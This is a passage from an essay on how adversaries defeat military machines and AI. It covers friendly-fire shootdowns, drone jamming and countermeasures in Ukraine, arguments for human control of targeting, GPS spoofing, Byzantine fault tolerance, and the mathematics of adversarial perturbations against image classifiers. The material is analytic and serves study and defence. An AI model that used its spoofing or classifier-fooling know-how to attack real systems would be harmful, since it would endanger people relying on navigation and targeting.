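A supply convoy far behind the front may be below even that threshold, in which case it should take the quicker road. Closer to the front, it should randomise its route. But last month's records are a poor guide to *q*, because the enemy chooses *q*. If convoys return to road A after every quiet month, the enemy can hold off for a month and then ambush them there.

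Protecting a surveillance drone might require a second sensor, which adds weight and shortens each flight. Suppose the sensor loses 5% of the drone's useful observation on a quiet day and saves 45% on a day when the enemy interferes. The threshold for adding it is again interference on 10% of days. A drone watching a calm border may never face that much, while one above a front where the enemy jams signals every day faces far more.

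Strike systems go where the enemy is, so protecting their guidance is usually worthwhile. But in target selection, wrongly expecting an enemy can kill a friend or a civilian. The relevant *q* there is the chance that the particular object is hostile, which can be tiny even in the middle of a war.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight path as it began its descent matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Those criteria were very broad because they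 covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. In the inquiry's view, they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In terms of worst-case design, the software guarded against too many enemy actions, which put friendly aircraft at risk.

Ordinary failures also contributed to the shootdown. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded query, had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew received no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited,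 the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The inquiry also blamed the rules of engagement and the planning of aircraft routes.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The other aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down in April. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

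The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board blamed the shootdowns partly on an identification system that had already performed badly in many exercises, and partly on poor links between air-defence systems. It also criticised a largely automatic operating method. That method suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

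The Patriots mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties. Although that is only about one in 20,000, three people died. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy targets that slightly looser criteria for firing could have done more harm than the enemy missiles.

Iraq did not cause either shootdown, so better reasoning about enemy tricks would not have prevented them. A working transponder would probably have saved the Tornado. But the advice to use tighter criteria depends on knowing which missiles the enemy has. If Iraq had secretly bought an unfamiliar missile, a battery prepared only for the known ones might have let it through.

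Such accidents still happen. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at American aircraft over the Red Sea, destroying one F/A-18F and narrowly missing another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic.

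### The contest over drone links in Ukraine

In Ukraine, where the enemy is nearly always present, the argument for quick replacement rests on how soon each side learns to counter the other's designs. Both have strong reason to try, given how heavily the fighting relies on drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones made over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

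When Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022, small attack drones took their orders by radio and larger ones relied on satellite navigation. Jamming works against both. In РБК-Украина's *20-канальные антенны и ИИ-донаведение* (August 2026), Timofey Yurkov, co-founder of the Ukrainian jammer manufacturer Contra-Drone, described how Russia responded. Its large drones at first had ordinary GPS antennas, which noise on the right frequency could defeat. Russia then fitted antennas with several elements, which can reject interference from particular directions. These had four elements at first, then eight, 12 and 16. By August 2026, according to Contra-Drone, Russia had bought large batches of 20-channel systems from China. Yurkov says defenders now need more jammers around each power station, although he has a commercial interest in saying so. Russia has also kept adding new radio frequencies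 for controlling its drones.

A fibre-optic drone receives its commands through a thin cable that it unrolls behind it as it flies, instead of by radio, so a jammer can't block them. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about 20%.

UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the cable's price then rose from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, partly because data centres also need fibre. Suppose a drone costs $500 without its link and has to fly 30 kilometres. At the old price, the cable adds $120, so a fibre drone is worth buying if it succeeds at least 620 ÷ 500 = 1.24 times as often as a radio drone. At $30 per kilometre, the cable adds $900, and the drone has to succeed at least 2.8 times as often. Some Ukrainian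 manufacturers have gone back to wireless control or to Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300.

Machine vision can keep a drone on target through jamming without a cable. The operator chooses a target on the screen, and software follows it through the drone's camera even if the link fails. Ukrainian engineers have worked on AI guidance for strike drones since 2023, according to an aviation expert in 24 Канал's *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів*. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, dates Russia's work on autonomous guidance to the same year. Главком's *Штучний інтелект допомагає ЗСУ нищити ворога* reported that Ukraine's defence ministry counted over 70 systems with AI or machine vision in use by August 2026. The ministry said people still made the final decision about targets. Yurkov considered the Russian version immature. It often lost a moving vehicle that did not stand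 out from its background.

Long-range drones can also navigate by camera. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, October 2026) reports a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Russia's Geran drones now compare the ground with stored images, which makes satellite jamming less useful. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected the target itself. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December.

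When jamming fails, defenders have to shoot drones down, and Russia has made that harder by building faster ones. According to CNA's *Russia’s new jet‑powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine*, the propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at 185 km/h, the jet-powered Geran-3 (2025) at 330 km/h, the Geran-4 (later in 2025) at 500 km/h, and the Geran-5 (August 2026) at about 600 km/h. In September 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said that Ukraine was intercepting only about 60% of Geran-5s, compared with 95% of other types.

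These numbers need some caution. Ukraine's General Staff put the interception rate for the Geran-4 at nearly 60% over three months in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. That fits the Air Force's 95% for other types only if Geran-4s were a small share of those types. Both figures come from one side in the war. They also count only interceptions, and some of the drones that got past the defences may still have missed their targets.

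New airframes took Russia months, but software can change much faster. Zhang and colleagues estimate that after noticing an attack on an AI system, a military needs days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to distribute new software and weeks to train people in new tactics. Suppose the enemy finds a new countermeasure every 60 days and each fix takes 30 days, including the time to notice the problem. The system is then defeated half the time. A tougher design that the enemy needs 90 days to counter reduces this to a third, while cutting the fix to ten days reduces it to a sixth. With these invented numbers, faster updates are the better investment.

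### Replacement as a form of adversarial design

Supporters of adversarial reasoning can accept much of this and still argue that it supports their view. Frequent updates are useful because the enemy adapts, unlike a random hazard such as a landslide. Someone has to notice the enemy's countermeasure, work out how it functions and guess what he will try next. Quick replacement moves much of that reasoning from the machine to its designers. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which each side had to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device and replace it.

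Recognising that an adversary has defeated a system can be the hardest part of fixing it. Operators can tell something is wrong when a jammed drone crashes, but they get no warning when a model overlooks a hidden launcher. Zhang and colleagues admit that attacks of this kind are hard to detect because they are designed to go unnoticed, even though retraining against a known example is easy. The ten-day fix in the calculation above is possible only if someone notices the problem within those ten days, and a failure of this kind might stay hidden for the whole war.

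An update can also come too late. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko argues that Ukraine should have begun preparing an answer to jet-powered drones in January 2024, instead of rushing to find one within a month. After the Geran-5 appeared, the Air Force had to rely heavily on fighter aircraft to shoot it down.

A delay in fixing a flaw does less harm to an army that can replace the machines it loses. Suppose an army launches 200 cheap drones a day and a new countermeasure raises losses from 20% to 80%. If the fix takes 14 days, the army loses 200 × 0.6 × 14 = 1,680 extra drones. Ukraine, which planned to build at least three million small attack drones in 2026, could replace them. But if a city had four air-defence batteries and a shared flaw let the enemy destroy them all on the first night, the city could not replace them.

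## The case for leaving judgment about a deceptive enemy to people

An army may be able to fix a flawed weapon within weeks, but it cannot undo what the weapon did in the meantime. If an enemy tricks a driverless lorry, the army loses the lorry, but if he tricks an armed drone, the drone may kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. Some researchers and campaigners therefore treat an intelligent enemy as a reason to limit what machines decide alone. They argue that making the machines cleverer will not be enough, because the enemy will look for ways to trick those too.

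### What prediction needs

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war, not less. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sets out the reasoning. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters. Machine learning has made prediction easier and, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter, this raises the value of the good data and clear judgment that are used with it.

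A decision to strike shows how prediction and judgment fit together. Let *r* be the probability that an object is an enemy launcher, *V* the value of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of destroying something harmless by mistake. Let *D* be the harm the strike does to bystanders in either case. The strike does more good than harm if:

rV > (1 − r)C + D, hence r > (C + D) ÷ (C + V)

A trained model can estimate *r*, but people have to decide *V*, *C* and how much weight to give harm to bystanders. If *V* is 1, *C* is 9 and nobody is nearby, *r* must be above 90%. If the harm to bystanders is 0.5, *r* must be above 95%, and once that harm reaches 1, no value of *r* is high enough.

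People can automate a decision if they can fix these values in advance and have good data. Goldfarb and Lindsay think logistics and administration often meet both conditions, while strategy and command usually meet neither. In intelligence work, data are plentiful but judgment is difficult, so machines can help people without replacing them. They worry more about targeting, because a weapon with clear instructions but poor data may fire on civilians or friendly troops.

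An enemy has reason to corrupt both the data and the judgment. He can make the machine's estimate of *r* wrong by adopting tactics that the training data do not contain or by planting false examples in those data. After the weapon has taken off, he can also raise *D* by parking the launcher beside a block of flats. Attacking an opponent's data is already part of American military thinking. Grossman (2026) urges armed forces to seek "analytic superiority", which includes degrading an adversary's ability to collect and use data. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, treats a classifier as trustworthy once it has given accurate and repeatable results under its expected conditions of use, but an enemy will try to create other conditions.

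A machine that could reason about the opponent might make up for some of this. But researchers at the Dutch defence ministry wrote in War on the Rocks (2025) that no optimal solutions yet existed for a drone swarm that has to explore and divide up tasks against an adversary. This is a reason for caution, although a swarm can still be useful without an optimal solution.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue from economics and military history, and do not measure how often people and machines judge correctly. Their argument implies that if an army's strength depends on human judgment, its enemy will attack that judgment with disinformation and try to divide the army's allies. Junior soldiers will also have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, and sometimes reprogram the system.

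### One flaw in many weapons

A soldier may fire on the wrong target, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Identical weapons can, because they run the same software. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, bases much of his argument for human control on this difference. He lists several ways an enemy could trigger a shared flaw, including hacking, spoofing and "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a machine's predictable behavior.

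Scharre measures the danger by a weapon's damage potential, the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's power, speed, ammunition and range, and on how long the correction takes. Suppose a trick makes 50 armed drones treat friendly lorries as targets. Each drone carries four missiles and fires one every 30 minutes. If supervisors need six minutes to notice the problem and stop the fleet, the drones fire about this many missiles at their own side:

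50 × 6 ÷ 30 = 10

If the supervisors cannot reach the drones at all, the number rises to 200. If a person must approve each strike, they can refuse further requests as soon as they see the first error.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a hard case for this argument, because the batteries had human operators. Scharre claims only that people kept the errors from spreading. The day after a Patriot destroyed the British Tornado, another battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its radar. Scharre takes this to suggest that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

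After the loss of the Tornado, the batteries stayed on standby to prevent automatic firing, but this did not save the F/A-18. In Scharre's account, a false missile track appeared on the system, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator switched his battery to "ready", not knowing or forgetting that it would then fire automatically. Operators at several posts made the same mistake, so differences between people may offer little protection when they all rely on the same false data.

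Scharre also describes a case in which a person corrected a machine. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. Although this was a random hazard, Petrov recognised that the alarm was false by thinking about what an intelligent adversary would do.

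In the other case, an American weapons officer was steering a missile towards a reported radar in Serbia in April 1999. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and he saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing the crew could identify as a radar. These two cases show what human judgment can add, but not how often it does, because the person was right in both.

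### The humanitarian objection

A commander is responsible for the weapons he launches, so he must be able to foresee what they will attack. Scharre notes that when a weapon searches a wide area for radars, the commander can judge whether attacking radars there is acceptable in general but cannot consider each radar and the people near it.

Enemy action makes an autonomous weapon harder to predict, because past tests do not show how often a new trick will succeed. In a 2023 review, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

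The two organisations want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, and any weapon that by its nature selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. They use the word "control" because it covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross also supports a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. These proposals go further than Scharre's argument, which concerns safety and assumes that armed forces can use some autonomous weapons lawfully, for example against military vehicles where no civilians are present.

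### Limits that do not depend on spotting the trick

Strict limits on area and duration work even if the machine fails to detect an enemy's deception. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. The Harpy, a small aircraft that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. An enemy therefore has at least 33 times as long to put a false target in front of the Harpy. Since 2023 the Pentagon's directive has required designers to limit where autonomous weapons attack as well as for how long.

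Another rule is that a machine should stop or ask an operator when conditions change, but it can do so only if it detects the change. It may recognise fog or a broken sensor but miss a decoy, because an enemy designs the decoy to look like something the machine is built to recognise. An enemy who learns what makes the machine stop can also stop it on purpose.

The loss of radio contact is easier to detect, and designers have to decide in advance what an armed vehicle may do when it happens. Scharre groups the options into three sets of rules:

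| Rules when contact is lost | Attack targets that people have already approved | Use lethal force in self-defence | Attack new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Limited | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Independent confirmation before firing protects against errors by either the software or the operator. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, automatically marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. An operator then checks that each target is a real rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. If a decoy fools the software 30% of the time and the operator 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, it fools both 9% of the time. The figure could be as high as 30% if the operator sees only the picture that fooled the software, and it is 30% if the operator has learned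 to trust the software without question.

### When jamming removes the operator

Kott's starting point is that the enemy chooses when to jam, which is a weakness in every rule that relies on an operator. The enemy can show the drones a false target and block their radio links at the same moment, so that nobody can call them back.

Scharre replies that contact is seldom all or nothing. Links that resist jamming carry less data over shorter distances, but a drone needs little capacity to send a picture of a target and receive an answer. A person in a vehicle some distance behind could approve each strike, though they would be nearer to the fighting than an operator at a distant base.

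Jamming is a stronger argument for onboard guidance than for letting a machine choose its own targets. Software that tracks a target a person has already chosen is carrying out that person's decision, and a drone can navigate home without contacting its operator. The main disagreement is about targets that appear after contact is lost. A fail-safe drone that finds an undefended launcher then has to let it go. Scharre sees potential value in letting a drone defend itself when cut off, but thinks the need for autonomous attacks on new targets is much less clear.

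### An enemy can deceive people too

On the night of 5 January 2025, Édouard Maurin was in a command post near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, with Ukrainian troops who knew that the Russians were listening to their radio. The Ukrainians did not know which side held a trench at Kotlyne that their men were due to occupy the next day. Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that his orders were to pretend to be in the trench and call for help.

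Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker, along with a third who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner. They began to search the trench. The Ukrainians had learned from the call, with almost no effort or risk, that the Russians held the position. Maurin says his side used similar false calls in later fighting, pretending to hold ground while moving survivors out elsewhere.

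This is one participant's account, and Maurin now has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded a company that develops decoys. But the story is a warning against assuming that people will see through a trick. The soldiers in the trench understood war better than any current drone does, and they still came out. Maurin believes similar deception could work on automated classifiers, though he calls this a proposal and not something he observed.

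People do not have to be hard to fool for their judgment to be worth waiting for. Suppose a sensor flags 100 objects, of which 25 are launchers and 75 are decoys or harmless vehicles. Asking a person to check each one takes time, and one launcher in five escapes during the delay, so waiting loses five launchers. If the person recognises a share *g* of the false targets, waiting also prevents 75*g* mistaken strikes. When a mistaken strike and an escaped launcher are equally bad, and the person never rejects a real launcher, waiting is better if:

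75g > 5, hence g > 0.067

The person therefore needs to recognise only about 7% of the false targets. The required share is even smaller if some of them are civilian vehicles, because striking one by mistake is much worse than letting a launcher escape.

### When the enemy's machines are faster

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg described it in June in a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor the systems. It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

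The same document warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds them responsible for complying with the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The passage on autonomous systems therefore describes a possible future, not current practice. It relies mainly on the need for speed, which does not answer the concern about deception. Delay is dangerous against a fast enemy, but haste is also dangerous if the enemy is deceptive. The publisher's introduction to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army monograph, takes almost the opposite view, that replacing military judgment with faster computation will not bring an advantage in decision-making.

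Keeping a person involved may mean little if he has no time to think. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, US Central Command used an AI model to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. At that rate of one every 86 seconds, ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

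Ukrainian specialists, whose side faces jamming every day, still considered the operator necessary in September 2026. One told UNN that he did not expect operators to disappear even in the medium term. An operator can guide a drone to the target area before it begins searching by itself. He warned that if a drone flies 200 kilometres alone, an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman said that the software compares camera images with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator does. Irina Terekh, whose company Fire Point makes long-range drones and missiles, uses image matching for the final approach but still wants a person to make the final decision. These specialists were more concerned about error and limited understanding than about deliberate deception, and they were describing the technology of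 the time.

Whether to leave the decision to a person can depend on whether the system is attacking or defending. Suppose a ship's radar flags 100 incoming objects, 99 of them missiles, and half of the missiles will hit if the ship waits for an operator. Waiting then allows about 50 hits and prevents at most one mistaken shot. Scharre accepts automatic defence under human supervision in such cases, and at least 30 countries already had systems capable of it when he wrote. But an enemy can fire missiles just as the defender's own aircraft are returning, so that many more of the objects on the radar are friendly.

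## Does protection against random failure also stop an attacker?

Automatic defences and human operators both rely on sensors, radios and software, which engineers already know how to protect against accidental failure. Some of this protection also helps against an attacker, but much of it works only because accidental errors rarely match, and an attacker can deliberately cause matching errors. Designers therefore need to consider how an adversary would act as well as how reliable the components are.

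### Satellite signals that agree on a false position

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long signals take to reach it from several satellites, which gives its distance from each. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, so it needs four satellites to work out its three coordinates and the clock error. A fifth provides a check, because a faulty measurement will usually be inconsistent with the other four. Engineers call this check "receiver autonomous integrity monitoring".

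Let mᵢ be the measured distance to satellite *i*, and Dᵢ(x, b) the distance the receiver would measure at position *x* with clock error *b*. The receiver looks for the *x* and *b* that minimise:

S(x, b) = Σᵢ [mᵢ − Dᵢ(x, b)]²

If even the smallest S is larger than normal noise would produce, the receiver raises an alarm. With six or more satellites, it can also leave out each one in turn to find the satellite whose signal is inconsistent with the rest.

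A robot on a straight road shows the idea with fewer unknowns. Beacons stand at 0, 100 and 1,000 metres, and the robot is at 400 metres, so it should measure distances of 400, 300 and 600 metres. If the middle beacon is faulty and the robot measures 350 metres instead of 300, that measurement places the robot at 450 metres. The other two still place it at 400, so the robot can ignore the faulty beacon.

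An attacker who wants the robot to calculate its position as 450 metres imitates all three beacons, so that the robot measures 450, 350 and 550 metres, which agree perfectly. Similarly, if he sends a complete set of satellite signals for a false position x′ and clock error b′, every mᵢ equals Dᵢ(x′, b′) and S is zero. Extra satellites do not help if he imitates those too. His signals may even agree more closely than real ones, which always contain some noise.

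Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed that this works outside the laboratory. In June 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited Todd Humphreys and his students to try spoofing a small drone at White Sands, New Mexico, according to UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). The Daily Texan's *UT researchers hack yacht’s GPS system* (2013) reports that the false signals caused the hovering drone's autopilot to dive towards the ground.

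The following March, the captain of a 213-foot yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, heard Humphreys present his research and invited the team aboard. In June 2013, as the yacht sailed from Monaco to Rhodes, the team sent it hundreds of yards off course. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that no alarm sounded and that the monitors showed no sign of the change. Humphreys told UT Austin (2013) that he had not known how hard such an attack was to detect. The owners had consented to these demonstrations, which do not show how easily an enemy could do the same to a military receiver.

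Designers have since added several defences, including antennas with several elements, which can estimate the direction of each signal. This can reveal a single spoofer, because its signals all come from one place, while those from real satellites come from many parts of the sky. The attacker can respond by using several transmitters, but then has to position and synchronise them. Russia's large drones already carry such antennas to resist jamming.

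A vehicle can also compare satellite positions with its own motion sensors. Suppose a ship checks its satellite position every second and accepts it if it lies within one metre of the position predicted from its last position, speed and heading. Random errors of one metre to the left or right mostly cancel, so after 15 minutes, or 900 checks, they add up to about √900, or 30 metres. But a spoofer who shifts the false position one metre to the left every second can move it 900 metres in that time without failing a single check. To detect this, the ship has to compare positions over longer periods, using a sensor that the satellite signals do not influence. Many navigation systems use satellite positions to correct the drift in their motion sensors, so false positions can distort the motion readings too.

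### Accidental errors and forged messages

Digital messages raise the same problem in a simpler form. A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. Suppose a message gives a destination as 4729, and the checksum is the last digit of the sum of those digits. Since 4 + 7 + 2 + 9 = 22, the checksum is 2. If interference turns the 7 into a 1, the digits add up to 16. The receiver calculates a checksum of 6, which doesn't match the attached 2, so it rejects the message.

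An attacker who changes 4729 to 4129 can also change the check digit to 6. Longer checksums have the same weakness. A good 32-bit checksum misses only about one in 4.3 billion randomly scrambled messages, but an attacker who recalculates it will succeed every time.

Cryptographic authentication fixes this by adding a secret to the calculation. The sender and receiver share a key, and the sender calculates a code from the message and the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker without the key can only guess the code, and if it has 64 bits, each guess has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right. Digital signatures do a similar job without a shared secret, because the sender signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a public one. Authentication also catches accidental errors, so it can replace a checksum for that purpose.

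Military satellite signals have long used secret codes, and Europe's Galileo system has added authentication to a free civil signal. Both make signals much harder to forge, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them. A deceived receiver will then calculate the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own, along with a clock error that includes the rebroadcast delay. A receiver with an independent clock can look for that delay, but the clock has to be very accurate because radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second.

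Authentication shows who composed a message but not whether its content is true. In Kott's cyber-defence scenario, the agent Blue-17 rejected a neighbour's message because its signature was invalid. If the enemy had captured the neighbour and its private key, the enemy could have sent false messages with valid signatures.

### Machines that stop and machines that lie

A broken drone may stop transmitting, and the rest of the group can carry on without it. A drone under enemy control can do more damage because it can keep transmitting and send each of its neighbours a different message.

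*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, 1982) shows how many more machines a group needs when some may lie rather than only stop working. All the honest machines must agree on an order, and they must follow the leader's order if the leader is honest. The paper assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that each machine knows who sent a message directly to it. If up to *f* machines may lie and messages are unsigned, the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines. If machines can only stop, *f* + 1 are enough, since one will still be working after *f* have failed.

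A leader and two other drones, A and B, cannot guarantee that the honest drones will act together if one of the three is lying. Suppose the leader tells A to go north, and B reports that the leader told it to go south. Either B is lying or the leader gave two different orders, and A can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. A must therefore go north in both cases, since B may be the liar and an honest leader's order must be followed. For the same reason, B must follow the order it received and go south. If the leader is the liar, the two honest drones split up.

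A fourth drone solves the problem. The leader sends its order to A, B and C, each of them passes it on to the other two, and all three follow the majority. If the leader orders all three north and C falsely reports south, A and B each receive two votes for north and one for south, so they go north. If the leader tells A and B to go north and C to go south, all three honest drones receive two votes for north and one for south, so they go north together.

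The gap widens with the number of failures. A group that has to survive ten needs 11 machines if the failed ones merely stop, and 31 if they send false messages. Signatures reduce the number of machines needed. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that if nobody can forge a signature, three machines can tolerate one that sends false messages, because a leader that signs two different orders gives the others proof that it is faulty.

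Choosing *f* is harder for a military designer than applying the formula. The designer can use reliability records to estimate how many of 31 drones are likely to break down on a mission, but not how many the enemy can take over, and one shared flaw may let the enemy take over all of them. Jamming can also delay messages past the time limit the proof depends on.

### Why a chosen change can be so small

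Agreement among honest machines does not help if a decoy has fooled all their cameras. Cryptography cannot authenticate the scene in front of a camera, because the enemy controls part of it. The machine has to rely on its trained model, and engineers often test such models by adding random noise to pictures. Simple geometry shows why a model that passes this test may still fail against an attacker.

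Suppose a very simple model takes a picture with 10,000 pixels, multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight of +1 or −1, and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the model reports a launcher. Suppose the total is 100. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every pixel with weight +1 by 0.01 and raise every pixel with weight −1 by 0.01. Each change reduces the total by 0.01, so all 10,000 reduce it by 100, to zero, where the answer changes.

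If random noise instead alters each pixel by 0.01, up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. To move the total by 100, the noise would have to alter each pixel by about 1, 100 times as much as the attacker needed. Random errors in the ship's position cancelled for the same reason.

The general case works the same way. A linear classifier with *d* inputs calculates a score:

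w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Write ‖w‖ for the length of the list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, and measure the size of any change to the picture in the same way. To lower a score of *s* to zero as efficiently as possible, the attacker changes each input in proportion to its weight. The size of the change he needs is:

s ÷ ‖w‖

A change of size *t* in some other direction moves the score by t‖w‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between that direction and the weights. In *d* dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between any direction and *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction favours none of the axes, so cos²θ is 1/d on average, and the typical size of cos θ is 1/√d. The random change must therefore satisfy:

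t‖w‖ ÷ √d ≈ s, hence t ≈ √d × (s ÷ ‖w‖)

With 10,000 inputs, √d is 100.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) separated the two kinds of robustness in this way. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) then proved bounds on the ratio between them and extended these to neural networks, provided that the boundary between two answers is nearly flat close to the picture. It also showed that if a classifier has *d* inputs and an attacker can combine only *m* randomly chosen directions, he needs a change about √(d/m) times the smallest possible one. With 10,000 inputs and 100 directions, that factor is 10, so an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions still needs only a tenth of the change that random noise would need.

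The formula closely predicted results on real networks. In tests of four image classifiers, with *m* varied from a quarter to a hundredth of *d* and 1,000 random samples per estimate, the changes needed to cause an error were on average within about 10% of the prediction. For one network trained on ImageNet, random noise had to be about 400 times as large as the best chosen change. In another demonstration, the researchers hid the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a picture too faintly for a person to see, and the network misclassified it.

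### Where noise and attacks overlap

The same geometry also gives some support to the case for putting reliability first. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under noise and nearby adversarial errors are two signs of the same weakness. If a model sometimes fails when random noise changes a picture a lot, an attacker who searches for the closest version that fools the model will find one much nearer to the original.

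For a linear model, the distance to the nearest error follows from the error rate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each input and μ the share of noisy pictures that the model gets wrong. The distance is:

−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so if σ is 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Noise of that strength typically moves a picture with 3,072 inputs by 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, more than 20 times as far. When Ford and colleagues searched for errors in several neural networks, they found most of them at about the distances the linear formula predicts.

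Reducing errors under noise should therefore push adversarial errors further away, but the formula shows that this happens slowly. If engineers cut the error rate under noise by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, Φ⁻¹(μ) changes from −2.33 to −4.75 and the distance rises from 0.23 to 0.48. The attacker then has to make a change only about twice as large.

In the experiments, protection against random failure and protection against attack overlapped only partly. Training on noisy pictures made models somewhat more robust to attack, and training against attacks made them more robust to noise and blur. But both kinds of training made models worse at handling fog and low contrast, which are random hazards that a surveillance drone will meet whether or not an enemy is present. On pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, a model trained against attacks was 55% accurate, compared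 with 86% for an ordinary one. Another model, trained on noise, improved from 40% to 68% accuracy on noisy pictures but fell from 60% to 54% in fog.

### Training against the worst case

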